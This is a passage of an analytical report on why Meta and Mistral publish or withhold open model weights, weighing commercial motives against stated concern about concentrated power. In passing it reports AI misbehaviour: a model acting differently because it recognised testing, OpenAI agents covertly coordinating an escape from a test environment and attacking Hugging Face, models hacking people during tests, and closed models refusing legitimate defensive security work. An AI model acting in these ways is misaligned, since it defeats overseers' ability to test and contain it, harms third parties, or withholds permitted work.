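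When developers' values differ, one can release a model without having made any error. If everyone agrees that b and c are 2 and r is 3, a developer publishes only if its w is above 0.5. Suppose one developer in ten cares that much about dispersed power. The chance that at least one will publish is 10% with a single developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Better testing wouldn't change these figures, because the developers already agree about the facts.

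*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) finds a similar effect inside companies. It compares groups in which every member must approve a project with groups in which any one member can approve it. The same people, with the same attitudes to risk, take more risks as a group when one member's approval is enough. Developers that can each publish alone resemble the second kind of group, so their collective conduct may be weak evidence of what most of them want.

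### When interest shapes belief

Private gain can also alter the other terms in the rule through motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusion one would like to be true, often by examining unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence. Suppose D, which stands to gain 2 from a release, persuades itself that the risk is 1 instead of 3. It now believes what B believes, and would publish even if the gain disappeared. The commercial test would then not reveal self-interest's influence, unless D's risk estimate rose again once it had nothing to gain.

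Pooling companies' risk estimates does little to correct such a bias, because companies that would all profit from openness are likely to err in the same direction. Outside reviewers help only if their interests differ from the companies'. Armstrong recounts that when critics challenged experiments on flu viruses that might have escaped or helped terrorists, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviews by scientists with similar priorities, and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge.

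A personal stake can also influence cautious people's estimates of risk. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's account suggests that AI safety specialists have a large stake in their view because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history, while the superforecasters would lose little by changing their minds.

A belief that changes in response to evidence may still have been motivated. Psychologists often attribute belief in conspiracy theories to motivated reasoning, yet *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that conversations offering evidence tailored to each believer substantially reduced that belief. Uneven treatment of evidence is a more telling sign of motive. A company that reruns every alarming test but immediately accepts every reassuring one is probably looking for reasons to release its model.

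### What public statements can prove

Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from podcast interviews, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 40.1% of the underlying disagreements concerned causes, 25.7% concerned forecasts, and only 11.1% concerned values. This makes it more plausible that companies that release weights and more cautious developers disagree mainly about what will happen, although the guests were discussing AI in general, not whether to publish weights.

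Values are also easier to miss than forecasts, because speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts. Koçak and colleagues infer the missing premises from the rest of each argument, but their method cannot recover reasoning that a speaker chose not to reveal.

Companies have reasons to choose their words carefully. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* describes powerful actors trying to shape policy by claiming that openness helps democracy or harms safety. B, C and D could all truthfully say that their releases disperse power, though only C publishes for that reason. Governments do something similar at the United Nations. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by saying the resolution would impede peace talks. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some vetoes probably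 reflect national interests and others a different view of the common good, and that governments often defend their vetoes by appealing to the common good.

Support for openness in general is also weak evidence that someone would favour a particular release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes David Evan Harris as opposing any single gatekeeper for AI while warning that unsecured AI poses an enormous risk that nobody can yet contain. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts spreading power more widely among the benefits of open weights, but adds that these benefits alone don't settle whether a given model should be released.

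A company's statements are better evidence when they are specific and made before it decides whether to release a model. They can show that the company knew of a danger by a certain date, or that it promised to withhold any model with a particular capability. Outsiders can then compare that knowledge or promise with what the company later did. A statement that goes against the company's interests, such as an admission that its model is dangerous, deserves more weight than one that helps it sell.

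Manski proposes asking people for probabilities, or for ranges if they are unsure, instead of inferring their beliefs from their choices. A company could state how likely it thinks a release is to contribute to a serious attack within two years. If it published the model despite giving the same figure as developers that withhold comparable models, a lower estimate of that danger could not explain the difference. Commey calls for release decisions to be recorded as they happen, including what substitutes were available at the time. Such records would make it harder for a company to change its account of its motives once the results are known.

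## Why did Meta release its models, stop, and start again?

Meta published the weights of its best language models until 2025, kept the next generation closed, and began publishing again in August 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and controls Meta, ran it throughout, and his argument that a few companies should not control AI hardly changed. Meta's record therefore gives some idea of how much that argument influenced its decisions when other things changed.

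### The Llama models and the letter of July 2024

Meta announced its first Llama model in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights, but about a week later someone posted a copy online. Llama 2 followed in July under a licence that let most businesses use it for free. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed permission, so Meta could refuse its largest competitors. Meta then published several more versions, ending with Llama 4 in April 2025.

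Zuckerberg explained the policy in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that openness would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

Zuckerberg's argument about safety rested on predictions. He distinguished unintentional harm, such as a model giving bad medical advice or escaping its makers' control, from intentional harm, in which someone uses a model to hurt others. He thought open models would cause less unintentional harm because many outsiders could examine them. He expected governments and big institutions to keep criminals in check because these institutions would run the same models with far more computing power. He also proposed that a model should count as dangerous only if it helps people do more damage than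 they could with information from a quick web search.

That baseline measures marginal risk. In 2024 it favoured release, because a chatbot that explained something dangerous was often repeating what was already online. It favours release less once models can act. In AISI's simulation, GLM-5.2 worked its way through a network attack, which no search engine can do.

Zuckerberg wrote in the letter that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving Llama away did not reduce its revenue as it would for a closed developer. He also wanted Meta never to depend on a competitor's closed system, and recalled the limits that Apple had put on Meta's apps. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reports that doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to break open the field by giving away a powerful model. A company that earns its money from advertising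 loses little by doing this, and it gains if its rivals then have to charge less for their models.

Zuckerberg never promised to release every model. According to Nolan, he said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make a model unsafe to release. He accepted, then, that a high enough estimate of risk would outweigh his reasons for openness. But he did not say which capabilities would make a model too risky, so outsiders could not tell when a model had reached that point.

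### LeCun's estimate and Zuckerberg's

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025, thought catastrophe from AI was much less likely than most people who worry about AI do. He told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous", and in 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of a threat to humanity's survival was "complete B.S." He has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause human extinction.

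LeCun's confidence came largely from a forecast about the technology. He argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world, the lasting memory and the ability to plan that even a cat has. He thought a machine smarter than people would need a different design that nobody had yet invented, and that engineers could build controls into it as they developed it. Anyone who accepts this forecast will see little danger in publishing a language model's weights.

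Zuckerberg does not seem to accept LeCun's view. He wrote in 2026 that people would be using superintelligence, AI beyond human ability, within the next few years. Both men supported openness but expected nearly opposite things of the technology, so LeCun's remarks are poor evidence of the risk estimate behind Meta's decisions. They also fit the timing poorly, because Zuckerberg began to express caution about open release publicly while LeCun was still at the company, and Meta returned to open weights after LeCun had left.

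### The framework and the warning of 2025

When Meta announced its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, it called open-sourcing AI "essential" but said it would, at least on paper, hold back models it considered too dangerous. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky to release* describes the framework's three levels of risk. Meta would stop developing a model at the critical level, would not release a high-risk model in its current state, and would think further about how to release a moderate-risk one.

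A model had to be very dangerous to reach the critical level, because it had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe such as the spread of a biological weapon. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked what "uniquely" meant if another model, or a small group of human experts, could provide the same help. If two companies each had a model that could supply an attacker with the missing knowledge, neither model would be unique, so on a literal reading both companies could release theirs. The group also objected that a model had to have every capability a threat required, so a model that solved only one hard step would escape the stricter rules.

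By then Llama 4 had received mixed reviews, followed by admissions that Meta had gamed benchmarks, according to VentureBeat. It reports that Zuckerberg responded in the summer of 2025 by reorganising the company's AI work. He created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hired Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead it as chief AI officer.

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a short manifesto on "personal superintelligence". He still wanted to share its benefits as broadly as possible, but he wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan took this as a sign that Meta might soon retreat from openness, and pointed out that companies also have a commercial reason to keep models private, because rivals can copy and adapt a published one.

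The warning is the best evidence that Zuckerberg's risk estimate had risen. He gave it more than eight months before Meta launched its next major model, and it was hard to reconcile with what he had been saying for years. But it also came just after an embarrassing product launch and at the start of an expensive rebuilding programme, when Meta had new reasons to keep its work private. He didn't name a capability in the warning or in the podcast remark.

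### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta launched Muse Spark, the new division's first model, on 8 April 2026. People could use it on Meta's website and in its app, and selected customers could try it through an API. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives no reason for withholding the weights. Quartz reported that an unnamed executive conceded that the model trailed rival products in some respects, and that the company hoped to open later versions. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised on launch day that the Muse family would include new open models.

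On the same day, Meta published a stricter safety policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the 2025 document. The new policy no longer requires that a model uniquely enable a catastrophe. If a model would "substantially contribute" to one, Meta must have tested safeguards in place before deploying it. The framework also adds loss of control to the risks already covered, which were cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It lists open release as one of five kinds of deployment and promises an updated safety report when a closed model becomes an open one. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta wrote that the same standards would apply to open, API and closed models.

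Meta may have kept Muse Spark closed because it would have failed those standards as an open model. Meta's tests put the model within safe margins for every severe risk they measured, "given its deployment context". That qualification leaves the possibility open, particularly for biology and chemistry, where Meta relied on the model's refusals. It achieved those refusals partly with guardrails that a downloaded copy would lack. For cyberattacks and loss of control, Meta found that Muse Spark lacked the necessary autonomous ability. A downloaded copy would lack it too, at least until someone trained it further.

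Another result might have made Meta hesitate. The evaluation company Apollo Research tested a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the launch and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often recognised that it was being tested and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly. If a model behaves better under observation, its test results are an unreliable basis for deciding to release its weights, which nobody can reverse. But Meta concluded that the finding need not block the launch, and did not connect it with the decision about the weights.

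*Life After Llama*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, offered a commercial explanation too, interpreting the API preview as a bid for the business customers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In July Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1, and Zuckerberg said the company was concentrating on strong models at very low cost. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 still lagged behind competitors' flagships on one coding measure. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, also in *The Batch*, quotes Zuckerberg complaining that other developers charged extreme prices, and notes that Meta, like Google, can subsidise its own prices with advertising revenue. Meta now sold access to its models, so one of the reasons Zuckerberg had given in 2024 for publishing them no longer applied.

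### The return to open weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). It also promised to release the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, in the following weeks. Those weights came out a little more than nine weeks later under a different name. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark Open.

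| Date in 2026 | Model | What Meta did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Kept closed |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Sold cheaply, kept closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Published |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Launched without a decision on the weights |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Sold through an API and subscriptions |
| 15 October | Muse Spark 1.2 | Published as Muse Spark Open |

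Two stronger models came out while developers waited. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wang called the first, Muse Spark 1.3, competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of every Chinese model, and that Meta had not decided whether to publish it. Meta then launched Muse Wonder, hoping to compete harder against OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's shares rose about 4% that day (AsiaOne, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the model's two versions the company's most capable yet. Three days later, Meta announced Muse Spark Open and wrote that it wanted everyone to have access to the best models.

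Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open before a full evaluation report was available. The company had published detailed results in a shorter document, the model card, but readers of the full report would find any faults too late to affect the release.

### Balance of power as a theory of safety

Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, alongside Muse Glimmer. In it, he presented the distribution of AI as the source of safety, whereas in 2024 he had mainly argued that openness was good and could be made safe.

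Zuckerberg thinks that because people want different things, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others', and no amount of technical work could make it benevolent to everyone. He also thinks whoever controlled it, whether a company, a government or the AI itself, would favour their own interests. In democracies and markets, people with conflicting interests check one another, and he wants AI to work the same way, with as many people and businesses as possible directing their own superintelligent agents.

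Three thought experiments support this. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would improve. If only one person had superhuman hacking skills, they could break into almost anything, but if everybody had them, people would use them to repair the world's systems. A single business with superintelligence would crush its competitors, but many such businesses would make the economy livelier.

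Each example compares one owner with universal ownership, but the actual choice in 2026 lay mostly between the two. Several companies sold access to strong models and could cut off people who abused them, and the question was whether to remove that control too. The examples also differ in how evenly the two sides are matched. In court, both parties are heard and a judge decides. On a computer network, an attacker needs only one weakness that the defenders have missed, so it is less obvious that equal tools produce a fair result. A thought experiment cannot show whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, because that requires evidence about each kind of threat.

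Zuckerberg also promises mostly a service rather than open weights. Billions of people would get free or cheap agents, which would run largely on Meta's computers and have a private mode that even Meta could not read. On weights, he commits the company only to "resume releasing some open source models". A free service spreads the use of AI but leaves Meta in control. Someone who really feared control by a few companies would want more than that from Meta.

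Publishing weights also does little to spread computing power, because a person who downloads a model does not get a data centre with it. Zuckerberg expects AI systems to start improving themselves, and thinks one such system might get a hundred times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computers. He proposes that Meta, other AI developers and cloud companies together build enough capacity to keep up, and devote most of it to goals that ordinary people choose. His plan therefore relies on large companies to use their power well when the danger he describes is greatest.

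### Are the cautious developers the dangerous ones?

Zuckerberg concedes that releasing capable models carries risks. But he argues that the most dangerous scenario for human control of AI is one in which leading developers train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound. He made a similar point in an interview, saying that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others talk about (Axios, *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, 2026).

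In Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse, a developer that sees others holding back should suspect that it has overestimated the value of release. A developer that shares Zuckerberg's view will instead see their restraint as a sign that power is concentrating, so release will seem more urgent to it as more companies hold back.

It also makes him hard to place among the explanations. His fear that concentrated power threatens freedom reflects his values, but he also predicts that concentrated power will make AI harder to control. If he is right, releasing a model prevents some of the harm that critics expect the release to cause. In his remark to the interviewer, he only ranks the two dangers, and someone could agree with the ranking while thinking both are very large.

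Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the most detailed reply to the essay, objects that Zuckerberg redefines safety as a question of who has power, when the first question is whether anyone can control these systems. Its columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, cites incidents from that summer in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI hacked people and organisations during routine tests, and OpenAI's agents used secret message boards to coordinate an escape from a test environment. Giving everybody an agent does not create a balance of power between people if the agents don't reliably do what their owners want.

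Zuckerberg answers that people will not trust an agent with their affairs if it works against them, so developers will have worked out how to make it serve its user by the time billions of people use one. This would hold for faults that users notice, but not for a model that behaves well in ordinary use and badly in rare situations, or one that behaves well because it believes someone is watching, as Meta's model sometimes did in Apollo's tests.

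An OpenAI agent that was supposed to be isolated attacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and both sides cite the incident. Platformer treats it as proof that developers cannot yet contain their agents, while Zuckerberg notes that Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch its weaknesses. The two accounts are compatible, but Zuckerberg's choice of detail suggests that when he considers evidence of danger, he focuses on the part that favours release.

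Platformer also finds the essay's policy proposals convenient for Meta. Faster construction would help it build data centres, export controls on chips hold back its Chinese competitors, and looser rules on training data would help it in lawsuits over the works it trained on. Zuckerberg defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which would let Meta learn from stronger closed models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were asking the US government for help against large-scale distillation. Zuckerberg would have had good reasons to write much of the essay even if he did not believe it, though that does not make its argument about power wrong.

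Not everyone at Meta shares his view either. Platformer reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July calling on the US government to develop a way to slow AI development. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among them.

### Biological risk

Zuckerberg treats biological and chemical weapons more cautiously than hacking. He recommends "additional humility", because there are few precedents for judging how likely an attack is. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble with them, perhaps because it is less profitable than cybercrime. He wants AI developers to keep reducing the risk in their models, but would put most of the effort into controlling dangerous materials and speeding up the approval of new medicines. He would change the strategy if harmful cases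 began to appear.

How much AI adds to the risk depends on why such attacks have been rare. If few people wanted to carry one out, better AI would change little. If more people wanted to but lacked the skill, AI could supply it, and the rarity of past attacks would be a poor guide to the future. Zuckerberg suggests the first explanation but offers no evidence against the second.

Admitting how little we know about a danger is also no reason to release a model, because the less people know about the danger, the more their honest estimates of it will differ, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

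Waiting for harmful cases is a reasonable policy for a service, but Meta could not recall published weights after they had helped an attacker. It could only decline to publish its next model. Platformer similarly objects that the essay never explains how to handle a harm that leaves no second chance, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg's controls on materials and faster cures are a partial answer, since they would work before or during such an event, but he doesn't explain how the risk should affect the decision whether to release a model.

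The column is less fair on timing, portraying Zuckerberg as treating any precaution that delays American releases by a month as a hazard. He does write that such a delay could add significant risk, but also that taking longer may lead to safer solutions when American developers are more than a few months ahead. He would also give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could start repairing critical systems before the public got access.

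### The board's new role

In the essay, Zuckerberg announces one change in how Meta makes these decisions. Under Meta's April 2026 framework, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk approved a model for deployment. Under the new arrangement, the independent members of Meta's board would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them. Zuckerberg writes that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. He encourages other developers to do something similar and thinks an industry-wide version would help.

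A second opinion can catch one person's error, which is the kind of mistake the curse selects for, but it is less clear how much the board can do. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes in the company, so the directors owe their seats to him. They also have an interest in Meta's success, and would not correct an error that came from that interest. Their task is to compare a model with Meta's own criteria, so they could approve a release that met those criteria even if every other developer thought it too dangerous. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open in October, it referred to the framework's thresholds but did not mention the board.

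### What the closed period shows

Meta's record on the first two tests of motive is mixed. On evidence of danger, it tightened its written standards and gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, but it did not cite any test result as its reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. On other ways of dispersing power, Zuckerberg offers a free service as the main one, and rejects tighter restrictions on what individuals can use on the grounds that they lead to centralisation. He does not discuss having auditors or several public bodies share access to dangerous capabilities.

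The third test is what a company does when its commercial position changes, and Meta's record is the most informative on this. The fear of concentrated power was as strong an argument for releasing Muse Spark in April 2026 as it had been for releasing Llama in 2024, and it may have been stronger, since the leading American models were closed. Zuckerberg repeated the argument in August without suggesting that it had lapsed in between. Something else must have led Meta to withhold Muse Spark's weights in April.

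The decision rule, b + w·c − r + s > 0, shows how Meta's decision could change while its values and risk estimate stayed the same. Suppose Meta puts the ordinary benefit of a release (b) and the amount of power it disperses (c) at 2 each, the risk (r) at 2.5, and the weight it gives to dispersed power (w) at 0.5. Before any private gain or loss (s), a release scores +0.5. In 2024 publishing helped the business a little, so Meta published. In April 2026 it wanted to sell its new model, and if publishing would have meant a private loss of 1, the score falls to −0.5 and Meta withholds the model. By October that kind of model was no longer Meta's best, publishing it meant almost no loss, and the score was positive again.

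The closed period therefore shows that in April Zuckerberg's concern about power was too weak to outweigh whatever reasons Meta had for staying closed, but it does not show that the concern was insincere.

A change in risk could also explain why Meta stopped and started again. Meta might have thought Muse Spark too dangerous to release openly in April, then decided that an open release would add little risk once Moonshot had shipped Kimi K3 in July. Zuckerberg's 2025 warning supports this reading. But when he wrote in August that Meta would resume releasing open models, he said this was because Meta Superintelligence Labs was now up and running, not because the danger had fallen. Muse Spark also trailed its rivals when it came out, and the version Meta released openly six months later was improved.

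In April, Meta was behind and kept its model closed, which doesn't fit the usual commercial explanation that companies give their models away when they are behind. The explanation fits better if we add that Meta was trying to become a seller. Zuckerberg writes in the essay that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, because competitors copy new ideas within months. A company that believes this will keep its newest model closed but loses little by releasing an older one. Legal advantages probably had little influence on Meta's decisions, because the European Union's AI Act eases some duties for open-source models but, as Constantin points out, not for those powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

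On balance, Meta's business explains the timing of its decisions better than changes in its view of the danger do. Its belief in openness may still explain why it publishes models at all when it has little to lose by doing so, since many companies in that position do not. Self-interest would be a much less convincing explanation if Meta published Muse Wonder while it was still the best model the company had to sell.

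## Why does Mistral release some models and keep others closed?

Zuckerberg defends open weights and expects superintelligence within a few years. Arthur Mensch co-founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 and runs it. He defends open weights too, but he thinks warnings of an AI catastrophe are far-fetched. He also thinks a few American companies are gaining too much control over AI. Both beliefs should make him very willing to publish model weights, yet Mistral has sold some of its best models only as a service.

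### What Mensch says about catastrophe

In December 2023, three months after Mistral published its first model, Midha and Mensch (2023) used the podcast *Safety in Numbers* to discuss what they saw as misconceptions about open source. Anjney Midha was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen is an investor in Mistral. The podcast's title suggests that AI is safer when more people have it, an argument Zuckerberg made at length seven months later.

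Mensch was blunter the following April, in an interview with the *New York Times*. *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024) reports that he described the industry's fascination with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task as well as a person, as "very religious". He said that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as a strong atheist he didn't believe in it. Like LeCun's view, this is a forecast about the technology, and it doesn't address how much harm someone could do with a less capable model.

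In February 2026 Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, described the extreme risks of AI as science fiction, speaking to *Le Monde* and the radio station France Inter at the AI summit in New Delhi. *Le Monde*'s report, *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, contrasts his remarks with two recent warnings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested an international agency for AI like the one for atomic energy, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written about AI's possible use in making biological weapons. Mensch replied that such warnings were "mostly distraction tactics". He thought the real danger in the near future was AI's influence on how people think and vote.

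Mensch disagreed with his competitors' estimate of the risk and also accused them of bad faith, which makes his own estimate harder to change. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, other developers' restraint is evidence against a release because they have judged the release honestly. Someone who thinks other developers' warnings are insincere has little reason to learn from them. Altman and Amodei have a commercial interest in how governments treat AI, but that doesn't show that the danger is small. Mensch has an interest too, and Hogg suggests that Mensch's wish for light regulation in Europe might explain why he plays down the risks.

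Mensch thinks AI poses some dangers. In a talk to engineering students, described in École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026), he said that armies could use AI to make drones more autonomous and battlefields deadlier. But he finds the idea of AI wiping out humanity fanciful. It is less clear whether he would say the same of a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon.

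### His objection to concentrated control

In the same talk, Mensch said that European industry would have a problem if it imported 80% of its AI from the United States and China, two countries whose interests increasingly diverge from Europe's. He also worried about assistants such as ChatGPT, which he said had ten times the power of social networks to influence people. He said that if two organisations owned the portals through which people get information, their power to control thought would be incompatible with democracy. As a remedy, he proposed in New Delhi that nations own their infrastructure and embrace open source, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI's Arthur Mensch Warns Against AI Power Concentration*.

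These concerns about power would remain even if AI could never cause a catastrophe. But they support open weights less directly than he implies. An assistant can influence an election because millions of people use it, and publishing another model's weights doesn't make those people switch. Even the compressed version of Mistral's Large 4 needs four Nvidia data-centre processors, so most people would still use it through a company's service. A closed European assistant with enough users would also reduce the American companies' influence. Open weights make it easier for many organisations to build assistants, but they also let a government or political party adapt a model for propaganda without any provider noticing.

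### What Mistral published and what it sold

Mistral began with small open models. In February 2024 it launched a flagship model, Mistral Large, and partnered with Microsoft, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Mistral AI*. Critics said Mistral was abandoning openness by selling closed models through Microsoft's cloud (Goldman, 2025, *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*).

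| Date | Model | What Mistral did with it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Published |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Published |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Sold as a service |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Sold as a service |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Published |
| March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | Published |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Offered as a service, then published |

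Mensch gave Goldman commercial reasons for releasing some models and keeping others closed. Mistral earned money from its premium closed models, its platform for businesses and subscriptions to its assistant, and it kept some trade secrets because they were part of what it offered customers. It had raised about $1 billion by then, compared with OpenAI's $18 billion. Mistral could not pay researchers as much as its rivals did, but openness helped it hire them because scientists like to share their work.

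Fear of misuse does not easily explain why Mistral kept Medium 3 closed. When Mistral launched the model as a service, it hinted that it would soon open a larger one, and in December it published Large 3. A developer worried about dangerous capabilities would more likely have withheld the larger model. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave Medium 3 no points for disclosing risk evaluations, outside testers or thresholds for unacceptable risk. It did give the model a point for measures against theft of the weights, which Mistral's terms treat as highly confidential. Mistral may have run safety tests without publishing them, but it said more in public about protecting the weights than about the harm they could do if misused.

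Competition is a better explanation. Mistral described Medium 3 as much better than leading open models such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, so customers had a reason to pay for it. Large 4 had no such lead. Artificial Analysis placed its October preview behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). The preview also cost over four times as much per task as equally capable open models (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mistral would have struggled to sell access to Large 4 as a closed model when customers could download a better one for free.

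Mistral still keeps its training data and methods private, which makes it harder for a rival to build the next model. Its licences may also be getting stricter. In 2025 it put up a billboard in Silicon Valley saying that most of its models were "actually" open, an implied criticism of Meta's restrictive terms. It published Large 3 and Small 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, but Franzen reported that Large 4 would come with a custom licence.

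### The business of independence

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for business continuity, because they fear that a supplier could cut off a closed model. That happened in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. A bank that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it throughout.

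Refusals can also interrupt work. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, its staff first turned to Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work, and then to an open model from Z.ai. Mistral argues that closed models block legitimate defensive work and that defenders need a model whose rules they can set. The complaint about closed models is valid, although the same freedom would also help an attacker.

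These arguments can help a European supplier more than an American one. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres and offers a version that it runs entirely under European law. Mensch told Goldman in March 2025 that European sales had risen tremendously over the previous two months, but that he didn't know whether Donald Trump's return to the presidency was the cause. Published weights can bring customers to Mistral, which then charges them for computing power, hosting and help with adapting models.

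Stock also warned that Chinese models might face export controls. By his own argument, though, nobody can cut off access to a model once its weights are public, so the warning applies only to future Chinese models. Access to Mistral's future models is uncertain too, since a customer with Large 4 has no guarantee that Large 5 will be open.

Customers could also have this independence without public weights. When Mistral launched Medium 3 as a service, it invited companies to get in touch if they wanted to run and customise the model on their own systems. A ministry whose contract let it keep its own copy would be as safe from a sudden shutdown as one that downloaded a public model, and criminals would not have the weights. Public release has other benefits, such as wider scrutiny and access for organisations too small to negotiate a contract, but European independence is mainly a reason to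 give weights to European users.

### What safety work came with Large 4

During the three-week preview of Large 4, Mistral gave selected testers, including state authorities, a version with less moderation and more cyber capabilities so that they could look for problems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* that the company had set 27 October as the publication date before this testing began. It published two days late. Setting a date in advance suggests that Mistral didn't expect a bad result, though it doesn't prove that the company would have ignored one. The feedback that Stanciuc later described was about the product, with early testers wanting more control over how long the model spent thinking.

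The preview scored 82% on a test in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral presents the difference as an advantage for defenders, who often have to prove that a flaw is real before they fix it, but attackers need the same proof. By publishing Large 4, Mistral gave everyone a tool for work that two more cautious developers had blocked.

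But the marginal risk was probably small, because Chinese companies had already published models about as good. On a similar test, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro matched the final version's 79%, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 76%. Large 4 trails both models on the broader Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, with 51% to MiMo's 56% and DeepSeek's 57% in Mistral's own chart, although Stock called it the best open-weight model for cyber work.

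In August 2026 Mistral also published Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images for harmful content. An attacker who has downloaded Large 4 can run it without Shieldstral and can also train away the model's refusals.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Mistral promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks. In late 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, listed Mistral among six signatories that had not yet published one, while 12 companies, including Meta, had. Without such a framework, outsiders can't tell what test result would lead Mistral to withhold a model.

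Mistral signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Mistral AI*, an entry in Europe Alternatives' directory of European suppliers. The code's safety chapter requires developers to assess, reduce and report risks throughout a model's life, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says it covers only models with systemic risk. Mistral classifies Large 3 as an ordinary general-purpose model.

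Large 4 may be different, because EU law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. If each of its 4,000 processors could do 2.5 × 10^15 calculations a second, and training used a third of that capacity for two months, the total would be about 1.7 × 10^25. Mistral would then have to monitor the model's risks after release, which is much harder once anyone can run a private copy.

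### Would either belief have been enough?

In an April 2024 interview, Mensch dismissed AGI. He also said it wasn't safe to trust American competitors to set the ground rules for AI, and that Europe needed its own champion. These views did not lead Mistral to publish its flagship model, which it had started selling through Microsoft about six weeks earlier.

His concern about American power could still be sincere. A start-up with no revenue can't become a European champion, so selling one model to pay for the next could have served the same aim. But Mistral's record on the commercial test closely resembles Meta's. Mistral charged for models when it could sell them and published them when it would lose little money by doing so.

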